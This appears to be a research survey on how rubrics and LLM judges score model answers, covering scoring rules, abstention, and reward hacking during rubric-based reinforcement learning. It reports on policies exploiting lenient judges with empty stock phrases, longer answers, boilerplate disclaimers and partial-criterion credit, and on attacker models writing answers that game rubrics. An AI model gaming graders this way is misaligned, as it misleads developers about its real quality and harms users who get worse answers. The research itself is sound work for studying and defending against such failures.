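Rubrics have thresholds too, though nobody states them. In the half-life rubric, an answer with the explanation and the caveat scores 0.58 whether it gives a wrong figure or none, so a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. If the rubric deducted 1.0 for a wrong figure, the model should give one only when *p* is above 0.5. If it instead awarded 0.7 for declining to give a figure, the threshold would be 0.7.

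These thresholds are the same for every reader, but readers need different levels of certainty. A quiz player wants the best guess even at 40% confidence, while a nurse about to give another dose may need near-certainty. If *h* is 0.25, a model that is only 30% sure will still give the nurse a number, and if *h* is 0.7, a model that is 60% sure won't give the quiz player an answer.

### Scoring the probability itself

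Asking for a probability avoids the fixed threshold. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The Brier score has this property. If the true probability is *p* and the model reports *q*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and the first is smallest when *q* = *p*. A model that is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it understates its confidence as 50%, and 0.30 if it overstates it as 100%.

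Asking a model for its confidence doesn't encourage honest reporting if the scoring rule rewards overstatement. *VB* also asks for a confidence level, but it scores a right answer by its stated confidence and gives every wrong answer zero. A model that is 70% sure and reports *q* scores 0.7*q* on average, so it should always claim to be certain.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rules. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *τ* for a right answer, −*τ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering pays when *p* > *τ*. Suppose a program answers whenever the reported *q* exceeds *τ*, and average its score over every *τ* from 0 to 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is

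$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (q-y)^2\,\right]$$

This equals minus half the Brier penalty, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. Training a model on the Brier score in effect serves readers with every possible threshold at once, since each reader can apply their own threshold to the probability the model reports.

Proper scoring works only for claims that someone can later mark true or false, so it can't be applied to much of what rubric judges grade. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

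### Models that ignore the stated rule

Models may not follow a scoring rule even when it is in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with a rule that gives *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *t* at 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with *t*. They scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Larger models do somewhat better. Four frontier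 models in earlier work abstained more as *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Training on the rule is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier, failed attempt to train one model with many different targets. It apparently failed because varying the target over the full range made the training signal too noisy. Best-of-*n* would still favour hedged answers wherever those answers score higher.

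### When the evidence doesn't settle the question

For some questions the only honest answer is that nobody can tell from the evidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 such tasks to test whether rubrics written by language models reward that answer. Each task has a small packet of documents and a question worded to elicit a firm conclusion. The tasks cover six types of obstacle, including missing evidence, false premises and credible sources that contradict each other. A certificate, hidden from the model that writes the rubric, lists what an honest answer must include and must not claim.

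The test has four steps. A model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric. Claude Opus, as the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku scores this answer and a prepared honest one from 0 to 100. Finally, a checker, also Claude Opus, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate. If *J* is the judge's score, *a*\* the attacker's answer and *a*<sub>0</sub> the honest one, the rubric counts as exploited when

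$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with 15 points for a percentage to one decimal place, 15 for avoiding any expression of uncertainty, and 20 for giving 0.0% on prevention because no trials exist, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents support no such figure, scored 36.

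On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric writers attempted, the share of rubrics that attackers exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. For three Claude models whose results were broken down by task type, the rate was 52% to 60% when evidence was missing, 16% to 24% when sources conflicted, and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks, on which the models' exploitation rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploited on 64% of them, and seven of the eleven models had rates at least that high. The researchers suspect that detailed criteria give an attacker a list of the false claims to make. Rubrics built directly from the certificates were never exploited, partly because the checker used the same certificates. Telling three of the models to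 reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%.

These results come from deliberate attacks. In a smaller test with no attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge kept the highest-scoring one. The judge picked an honest answer for all 13 tasks that had one, but the other 5 tasks had no honest answers. Of the selected answers, 28% violated the certificate, compared with 44% for random picks. The rubrics helped with ordinary selection, though choosing among five answers puts little optimization pressure on the rubrics, and nobody trained a model on them.

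A rubric could pass the main test by rewarding every refusal. To check for this, the researchers added 48 answerable tasks, 36 of which look like traps. Three models wrote rubrics for them, and in all 144 cases the right answer beat both a polished refusal and a confident error. This rules out only crude failures, because the generic rubric that penalised hedging passed too. A stronger test was hard to run because the attacker, when asked to write a persuasive refusal to an answerable question, gave the right answer instead in 11 of 36 cases.

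The exploitation rates also depend heavily on the checker. Given the same rubrics, answers and scores for the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. The two stricter checkers flagged every answer that Opus flagged. But all three read the same certificates and no human settled the disputed cases, so the true rate is unknown. The range of 8% to 26% came from one checker, and a stricter one could well have found more.

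### Telling warranted doubt from evasion

Counting uncertainty words doesn't reliably measure a model's confidence, because models use them inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the confidence behind a given phrase shifted from task to task. Most models ranked phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore much better evidence of its confidence than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "likely".

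A better way to judge hedging is to start from the available evidence. *ClinAlign* (2026) sorts medical questions by whether the user has given enough information, has left out details that a follow-up question could supply, or has a problem that only an examination or a test can resolve. A good answer commits in the first case, asks for the missing detail in the second, and names the examination or test needed in the third. "Consult a professional" is evasive because it would fit all three. Cases with missing details are the hardest to grade. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was ambiguous and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

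Changing the evidence can also expose evasion. Warranted doubt should disappear when the missing trial is added to the evidence packet, while a stock caveat or a fabricated refusal can stay the same. The standard must apply to both "yes" and "no" answers. In an early version of *ImpossibleRubrics*, the checker accepted a firm "no" to the question of whether vitamin D reduces mortality, although the evidence was insufficient. Qin and colleagues rewrote the certificate so that an unsupported "no" counts as a violation, as an unsupported "yes" does.

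Where the right answers are known, a developer can check whether a model was right to decline a question by asking for the guess it withheld. The prompt in *I-CALM* asks for a best guess and a confidence level after every "I don't know". Suppose a reader needs answers that are at least 70% likely to be right. If a model declines 100 questions and 20 of its withheld guesses are correct, its caution was mostly justified. If 85 are correct, it withheld answers the reader could have used.

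## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric

Training on rubric scores can go wrong because the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge applies it properly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these failures and found both. But rubric training has made models more accurate in some experiments, most clearly where the rubric contained the right answer.

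### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained the model twice in each field, changing only the training judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and most of its errors were too generous. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. It also costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use weaker judges.

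The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions, so any difference between its score and the training score comes from the change of judge. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

### Credit that the panel refused

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score rose steeply and peaked at or near the end. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's standard, training with even a weak judge improved the answers, but the judge's scores kept rising after the improvement stopped.

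To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and listed the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If answers gain credit for criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

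| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. Policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but under the weak judge their exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

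The rate is an imperfect measure of learned exploitation because it can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Once real improvement slows, a smaller share of the new credits is genuine. But Mahmoud and colleagues also describe training as producing more false credits of the same kinds, so a shortage of genuine gains probably doesn't fully explain the rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a repair, instead tracks the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

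The low rates under the strong judge (15–28%) are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect disagreement between equally good graders. Medical and scientific experts had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed. Agreement with these labels, scored out of 100, was 79 to 81 for the panel members and 80 for the strong training judge, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge was. The weak judge scored lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, even though the labelled answers came from older GPT-4 models that nobody had trained against it.

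HealthBench gave a more independent check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 of its conversations using rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop is about a fifth of the gain according to the published scores, though the paper's text says a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

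### How judges misread criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 described the judge's mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented and use the earlier question about how much of a 500 mg dose remains after 18 hours.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer does |
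|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States that 62.5 mg remains and that clearance varies between patients | Gives only the figure |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the drug level halves every 6 hours | Halves the dose but gives no reason |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | States that 18 hours is three half-lives | Discusses half-lives but counts two |

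In the first two types of error, the judge gives credit for something missing from the answer, while in the third it can also give credit for something false. The judges' instructions required every part of a compound criterion to be met, so the weak judge was breaking a rule it had been given. It made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model.

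A judge may give credit for a criterion even when the response lacks the content it requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a stent who wants to know how often to go for checkups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

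Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 judge-approved answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content in place, GPT-4o-mini gave credit 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. Both judges sometimes noticed that required content was missing, but they usually missed it. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant.

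Under GRPO, a single false credit can lift an answer that leaves out the required question above its group's average, so training reinforces the omission. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench rubrics, the training score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. This was worse than in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where the panel's score rose before it levelled off.

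### A stopping signal without a second judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which measures how much the policy's output changes when it is given the rubric.

They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. For each answer, they compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt. The gap is the average difference:

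$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left(\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose the answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −1.2 with the prompt alone and −0.8 with the rubric added. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as likely without the rubric (*e*<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.67). As the policy learns to write the answers it would give with the rubric even when it can't see it, the gap moves towards zero.

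Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap improved until the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training score kept rising. In medicine, for all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best. Stopping at the highest training score would have given a panel score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. These losses are small compared with the 13 points that the 7-billion-parameter policy gained in that setting, so even a badly timed stop would have kept most of the gain.

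Growth in length doesn't explain the signal. Answers became 4.1 times as long in the medical run with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the gap stalled only with the weak judge.

The same measurements suggest that much of the training consisted of learning to anticipate rubrics. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Without the rubric, no checkpoint in the weak-judge run scored above 0.38. But many criteria state the required fact outright, so the model may have copied facts it didn't know from the rubric.

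### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong judge largely removed the divergence between the training score and the panel's score. To find out whether the answers had improved in general, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

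In the comparison without a rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

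The other runs showed the same pattern, more strongly with the weak judge. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The self-internalization gap did not predict these declines. Under the strong judge it kept improving until near the end of training, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric and doesn't measure anything the rubric omits.

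The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Under them, judges must rate conciseness separately and score a response that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The factual correctness score also depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. Answers in this run grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, so the trained model could lose points for accuracy without making more errors per claim.

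Counts of the claims in the answers suggest that this happened. For a given prompt, checkpoints whose answers met more of the criteria for including content also had more claims in those answers (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). More false statements are still harmful to a patient who reads the whole answer. But the ratings don't show whether the main conclusion was wrong more often, which would be stronger evidence that training on form reduces correctness.

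The conflict was also milder on HealthBench prompts. On the 718 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, judges using HealthBench's rubrics chose the trained model 68% of the time, while judges without them chose the original 57% of the time. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Answers to these prompts became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times for the other prompts, which may explain the milder conflict.

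### What the rubrics paid for

To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and unclassified criteria carried the rest.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
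| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Some presence-based criteria reward content rather than form. About half of the total weight was for specific facts, such as that blood plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy, and a model can't earn that credit by adding headings. Those criteria produced nearly half of the total gain. But the share of disclaimer criteria that answers met more than doubled. Disclaimers can be boilerplate, and they contributed about a fifth of the gain with only 8% of the weight.

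An invented rubric with a similar balance shows how a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. It generally isn't, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. One response says only, "No, take paracetamol instead." A longer one explains the bleeding risk and covers every related topic, but concludes that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm.

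| Criterion | Points | Short, right answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the blood tests that monitor warfarin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false claims | 1 | 1 | 0 |
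| Total | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The long answer has already lost the point for false claims, so further errors don't lower its score, while each additional topic might raise it. Deducting two points for recommending ibuprofen would put the short answer ahead. But the rubric's author would have to foresee that mistake, and there are far more possible mistakes than facts worth including.

Published rubrics can have the same problem. Gunjal and colleagues give an example rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. In their weighted sum, the recommended dose accounts for only 19% of the total, so an answer with the wrong dose could still score 81% by meeting all the other criteria.

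The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 rubrics. Li and colleagues deliberately left out penalties. A model they trained with penalties scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them, and they attribute the drop to the grader's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Penalties that a judge applies badly add noise to training, but without penalties, training does less to discourage errors.

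This imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline in quality, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt with itself at different checkpoints, so that hard prompts, which have low scores and many errors, wouldn't distort the result. Even for a single prompt, though, any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate. A direct test would train the same model on rubrics with different balances, but they leave that to later work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) get closer to a causal test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in the judge.

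### Length as a route to higher scores

Even without training, a model can raise its rubric score by writing longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models gave concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. The detailed answers may actually have been better, since the instruction to give more detail also changed their content.

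Some developers therefore report HealthBench scores with a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where *s* is the score from 0 to 1, *ℓ* is the length in characters, and *c* depends on the version of the benchmark. An extra 1,000 characters costs 7.8 points out of 100 on HealthBench Hard and 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional. On the latter, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the correction and trails it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards.

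In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis of HealthBench answers, the trained model gained 9.6 points while its answers grew by about 1,400 characters. The length correction would subtract 4.0 or 10.8 points, depending on the version. Neither version was designed for the standard benchmark, so these are rough estimates, but length could account for much of the gain.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), average length fell from 683 to 364 tokens with the paper's own rubrics and to 425 with rubrics written by people. The original model's answers were long, so there was room to shorten them. *Health-SCORE* also notes that short answers can contain other shortcuts.

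### Evidence of real gains

The best evidence of better reasoning comes from tests where a program can check the answer, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics and compared it with the same model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The best rubric method did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond and 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms. The HealthBench figure is less reliable because GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final grader.

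Access to a correct answer made a large difference. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, which rose to 31.7% when the judge could compare each response with a reference answer. Training on rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%. Rubrics written with reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

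In another test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common mistakes, and it made no difference. They suggest that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. The wording may also matter, because their instructions have each of these criteria begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a response can avoid a "Does not mention" fault just by including one more thing.

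Li and colleagues report larger gains, but rubric scores improved much more than checkable accuracy. The table compares their models with the official chat versions of the same Qwen models. They trained a separate copy of each model for each field, so the two scores in a "trained on rubrics" row come from different copies.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, official | 45.5 | 37.3 |
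| Qwen3-4B, trained on rubrics | 47.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, official | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on rubrics | 58.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 67.2 |

The larger trained model nearly matches GPT-5 on HealthBench but trails it by 27 points on GPQA-Diamond. Medicine and graduate science require different knowledge, so the gap doesn't prove that the HealthBench score is inflated. A comparison within science is more informative. Li and colleagues also trained the raw 4-billion-parameter model to imitate answers that had scored well on rubrics. Its score on ResearchQA, which is graded with rubrics, rose from 40.9 to 70.1, while its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 36.2 to 34.7. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on both benchmarks.

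Accuracy rose most when the rubric included the correct answer. Fan and Yoon put this answer in each training rubric for PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about the abstracts of medical papers. Ordinary rubric training raised accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.2% to 70.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 48.0% to 51.6% for a small Gemma model. Judges may still have made mistakes, but they had the correct answer to check against, as in the mathematics rubrics of Xie and colleagues.

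Most open-ended tasks have no such label, and for these the strongest support comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the same model judged the plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

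The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. Where all three agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Its plans won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness. But they won only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, partly because they included unnecessary steps and complexity.

As a precaution, Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words, because early experiments had produced much longer plans. They also tracked scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which diverged from the training judge's rising scores after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, and they used the model from step 100. The experts judged the plans by reading them, so the study can't show whether the preferred plans would have produced better research.

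## Which of a judge's flaws training finds first

An LLM judge can have dozens of flaws, but a policy trained against it usually exploits only one or two. A list of the judge's flaws therefore doesn't show what will go wrong in training. A flaw starts to matter when the policy already writes the triggering pattern often enough to earn rewards with it. Which flaws matter depends on the policy and the questions as well as the judge.

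### A model that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, which began with a failed attempt to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family, judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer and replying yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the same stock phrase for introducing reasoning, and nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

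To see how common the flaw was, the researchers gave ten empty responses to twelve judges, using questions from five test sets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock opening phrases in several languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and test set |
|---|---|---|
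| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repaired | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge that rarely accepts empty responses on one subject may accept many more on another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on a set of mixed subjects but 28.2% on competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on competition mathematics but 17.6% on school arithmetic.

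Among the Qwen2.5 models that judged competently, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had the lowest rates, and the larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion, had higher rates. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero, which fits this explanation. But on open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

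To build the repaired judge, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled that sentence an incorrect answer. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary verdicts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on both. The repaired judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. But training on the ordinary verdicts alone had already lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the truncated solutions mostly removed the worst remaining cases.

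Later work has found more flaws of this kind, and some judges that mostly lack them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that simple patterns fooled every generative verifier it tested, while verifiers that output a decision without written reasoning tended to resist them. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. One of those studies searched judges' own output distributions for tokens that trigger acceptance, and these tokens raised false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic versions of the attack produced rates of 58% at most. When the same study trained policies against a yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs, and the other five did not. Similarly, only one of Su's first 16 runs learned to exploit layout.

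Newer judges vary too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 patterns on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol as the answer to 85% of mathematics problems, but accepted each of the other patterns at most about 3% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which flaw a policy would exploit. Under GRPO, training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure, the number of rewarded responses that a pattern should earn in each training step:

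$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

In one run with 256 responses per step, the judge accepted a lone symbol 69% of the time and a stock opener 86% of the time. The starting policy wrote the symbol in 2.46% of its responses and the opener in 0.66%. The exposures are

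$$256 \times 0.0246 \times 0.69 \approx 4.3 \qquad 256 \times 0.0066 \times 0.86 \approx 1.5$$

The policy began exploiting the symbol at step 40 and the opener at step 50, even though the opener was the judge's worse flaw.

Lyu and colleagues raised these rates by planting the patterns in a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They made three starting policies and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. The judges stayed the same, so a change in their false-positive rates could not explain a change in which pattern won.

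The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. A separate program checked whether answers were correct, and the policy never received its verdicts. For each pattern, the researchers tracked the share of test outputs that showed the pattern and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

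The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of the pattern's false-positive rate and the rate at which the policy used it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest rate of use in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Those 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. Six further runs each had their own starting policy and only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six. In four more runs, a rule rejected one of the patterns to simulate a repair. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

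False-positive rates did better at the rougher task of separating patterns that a policy exploits from those it doesn't. When an exploited pattern was paired with an unexploited one, the exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time and the higher exposure 97% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard questions, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

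Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began. But exposure describes the starting policy, so it does little to predict what follows the first exploit. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Once most responses in a group use one pattern, the policy gains only by switching to one the judge accepts more often. Fixing one flaw at a time may therefore achieve little. When the researchers blocked the winning pattern in two runs, the policy began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

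The experiment used one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that replace the whole answer. Without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues' run also had no planted patterns, but it collapsed, so a policy sometimes produces such patterns often enough on its own for training to find them. Calculating exposure also requires a list of patterns to look for, which is harder to write for a rubric judge that slightly over-rewards several kinds of good presentation.

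### Why exploitation needed hard questions

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

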